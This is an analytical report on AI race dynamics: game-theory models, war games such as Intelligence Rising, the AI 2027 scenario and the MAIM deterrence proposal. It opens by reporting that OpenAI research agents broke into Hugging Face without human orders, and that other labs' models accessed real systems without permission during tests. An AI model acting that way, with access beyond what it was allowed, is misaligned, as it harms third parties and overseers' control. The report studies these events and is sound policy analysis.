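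So a developer may be to blame even if nobody ordered the attack. A victim could also ask whether the developer ignored warnings, how quickly it stopped the agents once it knew, and whether the stolen material later helped its products. The main American computer-crime statute is hard to apply here because it requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq points out. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI on other grounds, including public nuisance. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. No court has tested this claim.

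It is also unsettled whether a government is responsible for an AI system that nobody controls. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2024) published an argument that existing rules on state responsibility can cover AI systems, contrary to the scholar Jaemin Lee's view that the question is open. A private company's involvement makes the question harder, because a company's acts are not automatically treated as its government's.

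Accidents like this are common enough to make the excuse believable, whether or not it is true, and each new one makes it more believable. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all acknowledged that their models accessed real systems without permission during tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. They blamed test environments that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Meta's model changed another company's internal systems. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, but it found no resulting harm and had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected.

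### Which company lost more time

Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace stolen logins and investigate thousands of actions. It found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it special access to OpenAI's models for cyber defence.

OpenAI gave up more. It blocked the test, cut back its research systems' access to the internet and rebuilt part of its computing infrastructure. It said the new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it. In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Any competitor that kept training during these pauses gained ground on OpenAI.

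OpenAI later faced legal and political consequences. California wants a court to order changes at the company and impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 cases public. An Australian parliamentary inquiry also questioned an OpenAI executive, who apologised for how the company had handled agents that accessed Australian government websites.

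Neither company has published a count of days lost, but the attack probably slowed OpenAI more than Hugging Face. Other accidental attacks could slow the victim more. These agents were looking for information and had little reason to destroy anything, although their access would have let them do serious damage. Hugging Face also had no lead in frontier AI to lose. If the agents had copied a leading competitor's weights or deleted its training data, the competitor could have lost far more than two weeks.

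Most of OpenAI's delay was also voluntary. A less careful developer could have repaired the flaw and resumed training within days, especially if it feared falling behind. The new controls made it harder for OpenAI to learn how dangerous its models were. After the attack, it kept ExploitGym switched off and did not automatically restart even its lower-risk cyber tests.

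## What race models say when the runners can attack each other

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, at the risk of falling behind. Game theorists study when a competitor would choose to slow down. They give each player a set of options and a payoff for each result, then look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices that no player would want to change alone. The best-known models of an AI race leave out theft and sabotage. But economists have studied sabotage since the 1980s, mainly among employees competing for promotion, and their results fit the AI race fairly well.

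### Capability, safety and enmity

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. Each team also chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

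A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of 0.4, at which a team regards losing as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

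Teams are less careful when enmity is higher and, in most cases, when there are more teams. They are more careful when capabilities vary widely, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins. More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows either capability, a 33 per cent risk when each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk when both know both.

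A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it must skimp on safety enough to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 results in a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.1 results in 0.1.

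### What spying does to the race

A team that reads a rival's plans and test results, but doesn't steal its model, learns more about that rival's capability. If both sides do this successfully, the risk in the example rises from 33 to 42 per cent. But with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities no higher than 0.5, the risk is lower when both teams know both capabilities (67 per cent) than when each knows only its own (78 per cent). Spying is most dangerous when it reveals that the race is close. A leader that discovers its rivals are far behind can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

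Stealing a model is different because it makes the race closer. Suppose a theft cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.1. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level also falls from 0.6 to 0.1, which makes a disaster much more likely even though the thief still loses. If the victim discovers the theft, enmity may rise as well. With a lead of 0.4, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the safety level from 0.8 to 0.4.

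Armstrong and colleagues did not include theft in their model, and a real victim could respond by improving its security instead of cutting its safety precautions. But the conclusion about theft seems more robust than the one about information. It requires only that a leader becomes less careful as its rivals get closer, whereas the effect of information can reverse depending on the model's parameter values. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to keep their knowledge private when enmity is high, but warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

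### Why saboteurs aim at the strongest

In 1989 the economist Edward Lazear defined sabotage at work as any costly action by which one worker reduces another's output. Promotion usually depends on doing better than one's colleagues, so an employee can get ahead by working harder or by making the others do worse. Companies face the same choice. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of this research, describes how the owner of the National Cash Register Company sent men in the 1890s to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel the orders they had just placed.

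A saboteur with several rivals usually does best by attacking the strongest. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) finds that more capable employees suffer more attacks, so the most capable may not have the best chance of promotion. This undermines an assumption in *Racing to the Precipice*. For teams that know only their own capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team is always more likely to win, noting that it would otherwise destroy part of its own capability. Once rivals can attack, doing so could make sense. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite research showing that contestants can, in special circumstances, gain by sabotaging themselves.

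An AI developer could look weaker at less expense by publishing little and keeping its best model for internal use, which would also make distillation harder. A company that depends less on customers and investors, perhaps because a government pays for its work, can hide a lead more easily.

Expecting sabotage also discourages honest work, and in extreme cases the best contestants may not compete at all. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and sport, because saboteurs elsewhere rarely leave records. One survey of Australian employees found that they helped each other less when their pay depended on outperforming colleagues. The people in these studies could usually see who their strongest competitor was. AI developers know less about one another's unreleased work, so they may attack the company with the best publicity instead of the one with the best model.

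### An invented race between two developers

The following illustrative example does not come from any of these works. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. The leader has a strength of 3 and the follower has 1. Each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength, so the leader starts with 75 per cent and the follower with 25 per cent. Each can attack once, which halves the other's strength and costs the attacker c, in the same units as the prize. They decide at the same time whether to attack.

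| Who attacks | Strengths (leader, follower) | Leader's chance | Follower's chance | Payoffs if c is 8 (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 and 1 | 75% | 25% | 75 and 25 |
| Only the follower | 1.5 and 1 | 60% | 40% | 60 and 32 |
| Only the leader | 3 and 0.5 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 77.7 and 14.3 |
| Both | 1.5 and 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 67 and 17 |

A developer that attacks alone gains 15 points if it is the follower and 10.7 if it is the leader, before subtracting the cost of the attack, c. If c is below 10.7, each developer is better off attacking whatever the other does, so both attack. The leader's chance of winning then returns to 75% and the follower's to 25%, and each is worse off by c than under a truce. If c is above 15, neither attacks.

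At costs between 10.7 and 15, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that for any fixed pair of choices, one developer would gain by changing its own. If the leader is peaceful, the follower wants to attack. The leader then wants to strike back, which makes the follower's attack no longer worthwhile. Once the follower stops, the leader has no reason to continue, and the cycle starts again. In the only equilibrium, both developers choose at random whether to attack. At a cost of 12, the leader attacks with a probability of 70 per cent and the follower 30 per cent. On average, this leaves the leader 4.5 worse off than a truce would, and the follower 7.5 worse off.

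Attacks also reduce the reward for getting ahead. Suppose that a developer competing with an equal triples its strength from 1 to 3. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 per cent if it can hide the improvement, but only to 60 per cent if the improvement provokes an attack that halves its strength and it does not strike back. Hiding the improvement therefore preserves 15 of the 25 percentage points gained. A developer with an overwhelming lead has less need to hide it. Attacking a leader with a strength of 10 would raise the follower's chance of winning by only 7.6 percentage points, because the leader would remain far ahead even at half strength.

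The number of competitors also affects whether anyone attacks. With a second follower of strength 1, the chances of winning become 60 per cent for the leader and 20 per cent for each follower. A follower that attacks the leader raises its own chance by 8.6 points, to 28.6 per cent, but the other follower gains just as much without attacking. Attacking the other follower would gain it only 2.2 points. If an attack has a cost of 8 points, only one follower attacks the leader, for a net gain of 0.6 points. With three followers, an attack on the leader gains each of them only 5.6 points, so nobody attacks.

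In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) reached the same general conclusion about lobbying, calling sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. AI companies have many competitors, which should make sabotage less attractive to them. But if the American and Chinese governments each treat their own developers as one national team, the contest has only two sides, which should make sabotage more attractive.

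### The price of keeping a truce

At a cost of 8, both developers would prefer a truce to attacking each other, but the follower would gain 7 by breaking it and the leader would gain 2.7. If investigators trace one attack in five, the penalty has to be five times the gain to deter an attack. That is about 14 for the leader and 35 for the follower, which is more than the follower can expect to win by competing honestly.

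Penalties can be smaller when attribution is better. If investigators trace half of all attacks, a penalty of 14 for the follower and about 5.4 for the leader is enough. If they trace one in twenty, the penalties have to be 140 and about 54, and the follower's is then larger than the prize. An agreement that sets the same penalty for both sides has to use the higher figure. Punishing only the follower would not work, because the leader would still gain by attacking.

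Sharing the prize could remove the temptation to attack without any investigators. If winning were worth only 50 more than losing, attacking alone would gain the follower 7.5 and the leader 5.4, less than the attack's cost of 8, so neither would do it. Bova and colleagues study a similar idea, a windfall clause, under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. They propose it to make developers more careful and do not consider attacks.

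If all developers pledged half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, the effect on safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues would be the same as reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5. A leader that is 0.4 ahead would then raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. But the developers would have to believe that the winner would keep its promise, which is hard if winning makes it powerful enough to ignore the courts.

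### What a defence is worth

When attacking costs 8, both developers attack, and the leader's payoff is 67 and the follower's is 17. If only the leader has a perfect defence, the follower stops attacking but the leader continues. The leader's payoff rises by 10.7 to 77.7, and the follower's falls to 14.3. If only the follower has a perfect defence, its payoff rises by 15 to 32, and the leader's falls to 60. When the rival already has a perfect defence, acquiring one is worth 15 to the leader and 10.7 to the follower. If attacking costs more than 15, neither developer attacks, so a defence is worth nothing.

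Either developer would therefore pay up to 10.7 for a perfect defence, whatever the other does. If both buy one, the attacks stop, but they may not be better off. At a price of 10 each, they end up with 65 and 15, each 2 less than when they were attacking each other. A reliable truce would give them the same protection without the expense.

An imperfect defence is enough if it makes attacking too expensive. The follower has to raise the leader's cost of attacking above 15, but the leader only has to raise the follower's slightly above 10.7, because the leader's own attacks have already reduced what the follower can gain. If a perfect defence took time instead of money, either developer would break even by giving up half its strength for it, since an attack would remove the same amount.

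### What the example leaves out

Neither developer in the example can cause a disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a follower that damaged the leader would make the race closer and the winner less careful. A leader that damaged the follower would widen its lead and could take more precautions. This is a weak argument for sabotage by the leader, because the attack might also increase enmity or make the follower take more risks with safety to catch up.

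The example also leaves out secrecy. It assumes that both developers know each other's strength and that every attack works. In reality, a developer may mistake a bug for sabotage and retaliate even though nobody has broken the truce. The example leaves out escalation too. Fear of a military response would have the same effect as a higher c and might stop attacks altogether, but if it failed to deter an attack, the response could destroy far more than the prize was worth.

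A truce would be easier to keep if the developers faced the same choice repeatedly. If both attack in every later round once either breaks the truce, the follower keeps it when the chance of another round is at least 47 per cent, and the leader when it is at least 25 per cent. This assumes that each side always notices an attack. The threat of retaliation is also less effective if one victory ends the contest, because a developer that thinks it is in the last round has no future truce to lose.

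### Recent models of the choice to race

Three newer papers model when a state would race despite the danger: *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025); *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by Tan (2026); and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026). Each model has two players, and neither can attack the other.

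| Model | Choice | How the players differ | Who bears a disaster | Closest thing to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Keep a baseline pace or accelerate | They are identical | Both, if either accelerates | Accelerating to punish a rival that stopped being cautious |
| Tan | Deploy the AI or wait | They are identical in the basic version | Both equally | A nuclear first strike, used only as a comparison |
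| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | One may be more capable | Both, with a 15 per cent chance if the winner raced | "Subversion", in which the weaker state races while the stronger one pauses |

In the RAND model, two countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence, which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. If only one country accelerates, its chance of coming first rises from 50 to 70 per cent, an expected gain of 16. If the shared danger from acceleration lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 16, both accelerate, even if both would be better off being cautious. If it lowers the payoff by more than 16, mutual caution becomes stable. Mutual acceleration also remains stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will face the danger anyway.

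Sabotage could help or harm this bargain. If a cautious country could raise its own chance from 30 to 45 per cent by disrupting an accelerating rival, accelerating would be worth only 4. Mutual caution would then be stable at a much lower level of danger. But sabotage would also give countries a new way to cheat. A country could keep its project at the agreed pace while secretly damaging the other's, and inspectors who checked only its pace would miss the sabotage.

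Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose between caution and acceleration in each round until one of them succeeds. Caution lasts longer if it brings good returns in the meantime and if success is unlikely to come soon. Each country has to be able to see what the other is doing, or it cannot punish a rival that accelerates.

Tan is more pessimistic about a race that has already begun. Suppose that deploying an AI costs 10 and has an even chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 200. A player with no rival would deploy only if a working AI were worth at least 220. A player who expects its rival to deploy needs it to be worth only 20, because the chance of disaster is the same whether the player deploys or waits. Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the threshold for a player with no rival to 420 but leaves the other at 20. Tan calls the range between the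 two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it.

This result depends on each player assuming that the other will deploy if it waits. The size of the disaster matters again if waiting might persuade the rival to wait too, or if a player could sabotage the rival's launch. In the example, a player whose rival is about to deploy expects to lose 100, so it would accept a loss of up to 100 to stop the launch, or up to 200 if the disaster were twice as bad. A worse disaster would therefore give the players more reason to attack, though it would not deter them from deploying. The threats of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rely partly on this incentive.

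Tan also expects the effects of monitoring to change during the race. Reliable evidence that a rival is far from deploying lets a player spend more time on safety, while evidence that the rival is close may make the player rush to deploy first. Spying could therefore make a race safer early on and more dangerous near the end.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states might stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. Their result depends mainly on how bad losing control of the AI would be compared with how good a safe win would be. They illustrate two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each is willing to pause if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

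In this model, one state still wins when both "pause", so pausing is more like working slowly and safely than stopping. A real moratorium would deny both states the prize for as long as it lasted, so they would probably find it less attractive than these figures suggest.

A lead changes the result. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause. It then pauses and the weaker state races whenever losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the weaker state steals enough to draw level, the effect depends on that ratio. At 1.5 the theft makes both states race, but at 2 it makes a joint pause possible. No government could estimate how bad losing control would be precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

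## War games in which AI developers hack each other

In a war game, people play each side and may try moves that the designers never considered, whereas a formal race model fixes each side's options and payoffs in advance. Prussian officers began teaching strategy with such games in the late 18th century, and governments and companies now use them to rehearse crises. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI, teams playing governments and technology companies can steal one another's research and attack one another's computers.

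*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from almost 200 hours of play across 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The journal *Futures* published a peer-reviewed version (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2025).

### How the game works

A game usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the teams typically represent countries such as China and the United States and developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a game takes four to five hours. A facilitator describes the state of the world, receives the teams' moves and announces the results.

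*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version with eight players. Each government had a president and a defence chief, and Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI research. Many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but they knew less about running a technology company, which is a weakness in a game where companies make half the decisions.

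In each turn, a team chooses two open-ended "policy actions", such as proposing a treaty, passing a law or ordering a break-in, and divides up its research effort. Teams choose their moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together. Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt others. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent assigned to a project.

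The facilitator also tracks a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. The teams' actions change these scores, which affect whether later actions succeed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact formula for how cyber power and dice determine the result of an attack, so an outsider cannot work out how easy it is to steal a model under the rules.

### What happened when teams attacked

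Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that cyber power was often decisive late in the game. By then there is more to steal, and a team with advanced AI may be better at breaking in. A team that spent the early turns on research and neglected security could lose the benefit of that research just as it became valuable.

Theft mattered most when one bloc led in hacking and the other led in AI research. A bloc that leads in both has little reason to steal from its rivals, who struggle to hack it. Allied teams could combine their cyber power to protect a project, but this sometimes failed. Attacks led to escalation in some games and to negotiation in others.

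This invented example uses the game's turn structure, but the dice rule is made up. The attacker and the defender each roll one die and add their cyber power, and the attack succeeds if the attacker's total is higher. An American company leads in research but has a cyber power of only 3, while the Chinese government has 5.

| Situation | Attacker's cyber power | Defender's cyber power | Chance that the attack succeeds |
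|---|---|---|---|
| China tries to steal from the company | 5 | 3 | 72% |
| China tries again after the US government helps to defend the company | 5 | 5 | 42% |
| The US government, with a score of 4, attacks China in return | 4 | 5 | 28% |
| The company has the 5 and China has the 3 | 3 | 5 | 17% |

In the first turn, the Chinese team orders the theft while the American government, unaware of it, uses one of its actions to propose talks. The theft succeeds. In the second turn, the American government uses one action to defend the company and the other to retaliate. It has none left for diplomacy, so its proposal lapses. The limit of two actions per turn can thus cause a theft to escalate into a longer conflict even if neither side wants one.

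The stronger defence cuts the chance that another attempted theft succeeds from 72 to 42 per cent. But if China tries in each of the next three turns, it has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A pooled defence can fail this way because it has to stop every attempt. Real attackers cannot always try again so freely, because a failed attempt may expose their methods or their helpers inside the company.

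These rules also let the Chinese team attempt a theft every turn without slowing its own AI work, because teams choose their policy actions separately from their research. That is fairly realistic for a state, whose hackers are mostly not its AI researchers, but much less so for a company, which would risk prosecution and losing its customers.

### Theft and retaliation in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about how AI might develop over the next few years, describes a similar chain of events involving two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's model weights, though perhaps only once. It has to choose between stealing the current model, which would help sooner, and waiting for a better one, which would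 give OpenBrain time to improve its security.

China waits until February 2027 and steals Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research into better algorithms. The thieves use an insider's administrator account to copy the weights in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. A monitoring program detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House, where officials see clear signs of a state operation.

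The American president then authorises cyber-attacks to sabotage DeepCent. China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to one heavily protected site with no outside connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August the Pentagon is planning physical attacks on Chinese data centres, while Chinese approaches about an arms-control treaty produce no agreement.

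The theft does not win the race for China. In August 2027, DeepCent is using the stolen model but has only half as much computing power as OpenBrain and is two months behind. By the scenario's figures, this is a larger technological gap than the six-month gap of mid-2026, because AI has sped up research. In mid-2026, OpenBrain's algorithms were improving about 1.5 times as fast as they would have without AI, so a six-month lead was worth about nine months of purely human research. Between June and August 2027, this multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so a two-month lead is worth between 20 and 50 months.

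Although the sabotage fails, China leaves the chips at its less protected sites out of the joint project because it fears further American attacks. New security clearance rules also sideline or remove some of OpenBrain's staff. Russia also steals research secrets from American companies but gains little, because it has no major AI project to use them in. A bloc that leads in hacking therefore still needs its own researchers and chips to benefit much from theft.

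*AI 2027* is a written forecast, and no team of players produced this sequence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the race between states, could mislead readers by introducing the forecast as one of several "wargame narratives". The forecast's authors wrote one period at a time, discarded a complete draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (war games played by discussion around a table) and comments from more than 100 people. But they made every decision for both sides, whereas in a game a Chinese team might have stolen the earlier model or answered the sabotage with a treaty offer that the Americans accepted.

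Some of the scenario's assumptions are easier to check than its plot. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, extends RAND's security levels to rate the protection of algorithmic secrets separately from that of weights. The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic support rating them separately. In the scenario, OpenBrain protects its weights at SL3, the middle of RAND's scale, by mid-2026. It is still a guess whether a state could defeat that protection in two hours.

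### Games and scenarios since 2024

In both Intelligence Rising and *AI 2027*, theft is a serious danger when the stronger hackers are behind in research. But they are not fully independent evidence, because people who work on AI strategy share many assumptions and can carry ideas from a game into a forecast. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later story on the AI Futures Project's blog, is not fully independent either. In it, China again steals Agent-2, though this time there are several strong American companies. The AI Futures Project also produced *AI 2027*, so the later story repeats the earlier assumption about theft without testing it.

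Exercises based on the *AI 2027* scenario include a player who acts as a rogue AI, a role missing from Intelligence Rising's four standard teams. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes playing one of these exercises with about a dozen people, in a world where AI develops as fast as the scenario predicts. One person was the American president, another represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler played the rogue AI. The added role seems sensible after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which no human ordered. If only governments and companies can make moves, an AI system attacks on its own initiative only when the facilitator decides that it does.

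The results of such exercises can change completely with the starting assumptions. One player took part in two. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international pause that let the humans win easily. In the second, China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. This suggests that a group could play the same game many times and learn mostly about its own starting assumptions. Two games are too few to show that a pause requires American leadership, and neither was mainly about hacking.

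RAND used a different design for its Robot Insurgency scenario, and Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of it in *Infinite Potential*. The participants play senior American officials who meet during a crisis, discuss what it means for national security and recommend a response to the president. Because the exercise includes only one government, it can show how officials might argue about a response, but it cannot test whether a rival would retaliate or negotiate. These later exercises therefore neither confirm nor contradict Intelligence Rising's main findings about hacking.

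### How much weight the findings deserve

There is some evidence that role-play helps people predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast what the parties to real conflicts would do. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the actual decisions. This is a good reason to prefer a game to one expert's guess, but the researchers could check their forecasts against what the parties really did, which nobody can yet do for a race to superintelligence.

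The evidence from the 43 games of Intelligence Rising is also indirect. It comes from structured interviews in which the game's three senior facilitators looked back over four years of play. People remember a dramatic theft better than a quiet turn in which everyone did research. The facilitators had also helped design the game and had decided the results of many of the moves they were recalling. An interviewer can reduce these biases but cannot recover what nobody wrote down. The findings are best read as a record of things that happened repeatedly in the games, not as evidence of how often they would happen in reality.

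Cyber power was important in the game partly because of the rules. The designers made it one of only three kinds of power. In the 2019 version, teams developed AI products and capabilities that could change the game's scores, so advanced technology could make a team stronger in other ways too. Hacking was therefore likely to matter late in the game. The designers may well be right that cyber power is important, since AI models have become capable hackers in reality, but the players' results are not separate evidence for it.

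The time limit may have a similar effect. Players know that the session will finish in a few hours, so the threat of retaliation weakens near the end, as it does in the last round of a formal model. Real governments expect to deal with each other for decades, unless they believe that the first superintelligence will settle everything. Players also don't risk prison or war. These differences probably make attacks more common in games than in real life, although someone playing a president for an afternoon may also be more willing to forgive than a real president facing an angry public.

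Avin and colleagues regard surprising, extreme scenarios as one of the method's main benefits, which makes sense for a game meant to prepare people for the unexpected. They asked players in the early free-form games to be realistic but not too conservative, and suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge research centre where much of the design work took place, describes the aim as helping decision-makers to test their assumptions. A single game in which a pooled defence fails is enough to warn an official who was relying on one, but estimating how often such defences would fail takes far more evidence.

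Games could provide better evidence about sabotage if their designers changed one rule at a time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe an existing type of war game that does this to compare how people decide under different conditions. Half the groups might play with strong attackers and half with strong defenders, or some victims might learn who had stolen from them while others had to guess. If teams negotiated much more often when they knew the culprit, that would support spending money on attribution. The free-form version ended with a discussion in which the facilitator revealed everything the teams had hidden. A facilitator who recorded each victim's suspicions before that discussion could measure how often teams blame the wrong rival, which is almost never possible in real cases.

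## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: a proposal to deter racing by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a policy of threatening attacks like those in the war games to stop any one state from racing to superintelligence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

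### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the danger of only one state having superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that such a state could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might even neutralise other countries' nuclear arsenals. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behaviour, because nobody could enforce them once it had superintelligence. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

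The United States and China seem to be only months apart in AI, so it is not obvious how either could gain that much power. Hendrycks and Khoja think the gap could widen suddenly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. People would supervise this work only loosely, so a recursion is also a likely way to lose control of AI.

The other main premise is that states can stop such a project. Frontier training needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer in a race can hardly spare. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will sabotage any rival project that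 threatens their survival, and that leaders who foresee this will not start one.

This is a prediction about how states will behave, but Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states accept the resulting standoff and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal blurs the prediction with the recommendation, and a defender who replied below their article conceded that the proposal could have been clearer. The prediction could be right and the recommendation wrong, because states that are bound to attack one another's AI projects might still do better by hiding and defending their own.

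Little public evidence supports the prediction so far. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks why governments have restricted exports but not yet threatened or sabotaged rival projects. They may not believe that superintelligence is close. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

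In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney puts rough odds on the prediction, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives the prediction about a 25 per cent chance of coming true.

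Delaney's figures imply a 42 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months, and a 25 per cent chance that it will do so and the United States will also back down. He gives the 25 per cent as the chance of the delay alone, but his second step already includes that delay. His figures also leave out the best outcome for the proposal, in which the threat works without China having to attack.

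### From spying to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. The examples in this table include some of Delaney's.

| Rung | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a rival's plans, messages and test results | It does not stop the project |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables | The victim may think it was an accident |
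| Overt cyber-attack | Disabling a data centre by hacking it | The victim can repair the damage and may retaliate |
| Physical attack on AI sites | Firing missiles at data centres or the power supplies they use | It could start a war |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | It would probably mean a war between nuclear powers |

Delaney's own list also includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers and nuclear explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulses from a few such explosions could destroy electronics across much of the country and set AI development back by years, but they would also harm millions of people who have nothing to do with AI. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the most extreme methods.

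A state would escalate gradually, because each attack gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious. According to MIRI, the attacker may also need to try the milder methods to find out whether they work.

However, an early attack is a useful warning only if the victim realizes it was attacked. The managers at Natanz blamed human error for the damage Stuxnet did, so they had no reason to give up enriching uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it couldn't identify the saboteur. That may be true of the risk in general, but a government that wants its rival to stop a particular project has to make its demand clear, and the victim can't infer that demand from an unexplained fault in a training run. Covert sabotage is therefore better at delaying a project than at deterring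 one.

### Measures to make the standoff more stable

Defenders of MAIM want governments to say in advance which kinds of AI project they would find intolerable and how their response would escalate, rather than attack whenever they feel nervous. Governments would hold regular talks to refine these warnings as the technology changed. They would also agree on ways to check one another's work, such as verifying where advanced chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. These checks would let a government tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot, and so avoid attacking the wrong one.

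Another measure is to build large data centres far from cities and from important military or civilian sites. An attack would then kill fewer people, and the victim would be under less pressure to retaliate. The threat of attack would also be more believable, since a government might hesitate to bomb a data centre in a crowded suburb. But the prospect of fewer casualties also makes an attack more tempting. Even a remote data centre may run services that banks, hospitals or the armed forces use, and Delaney warns that the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended.

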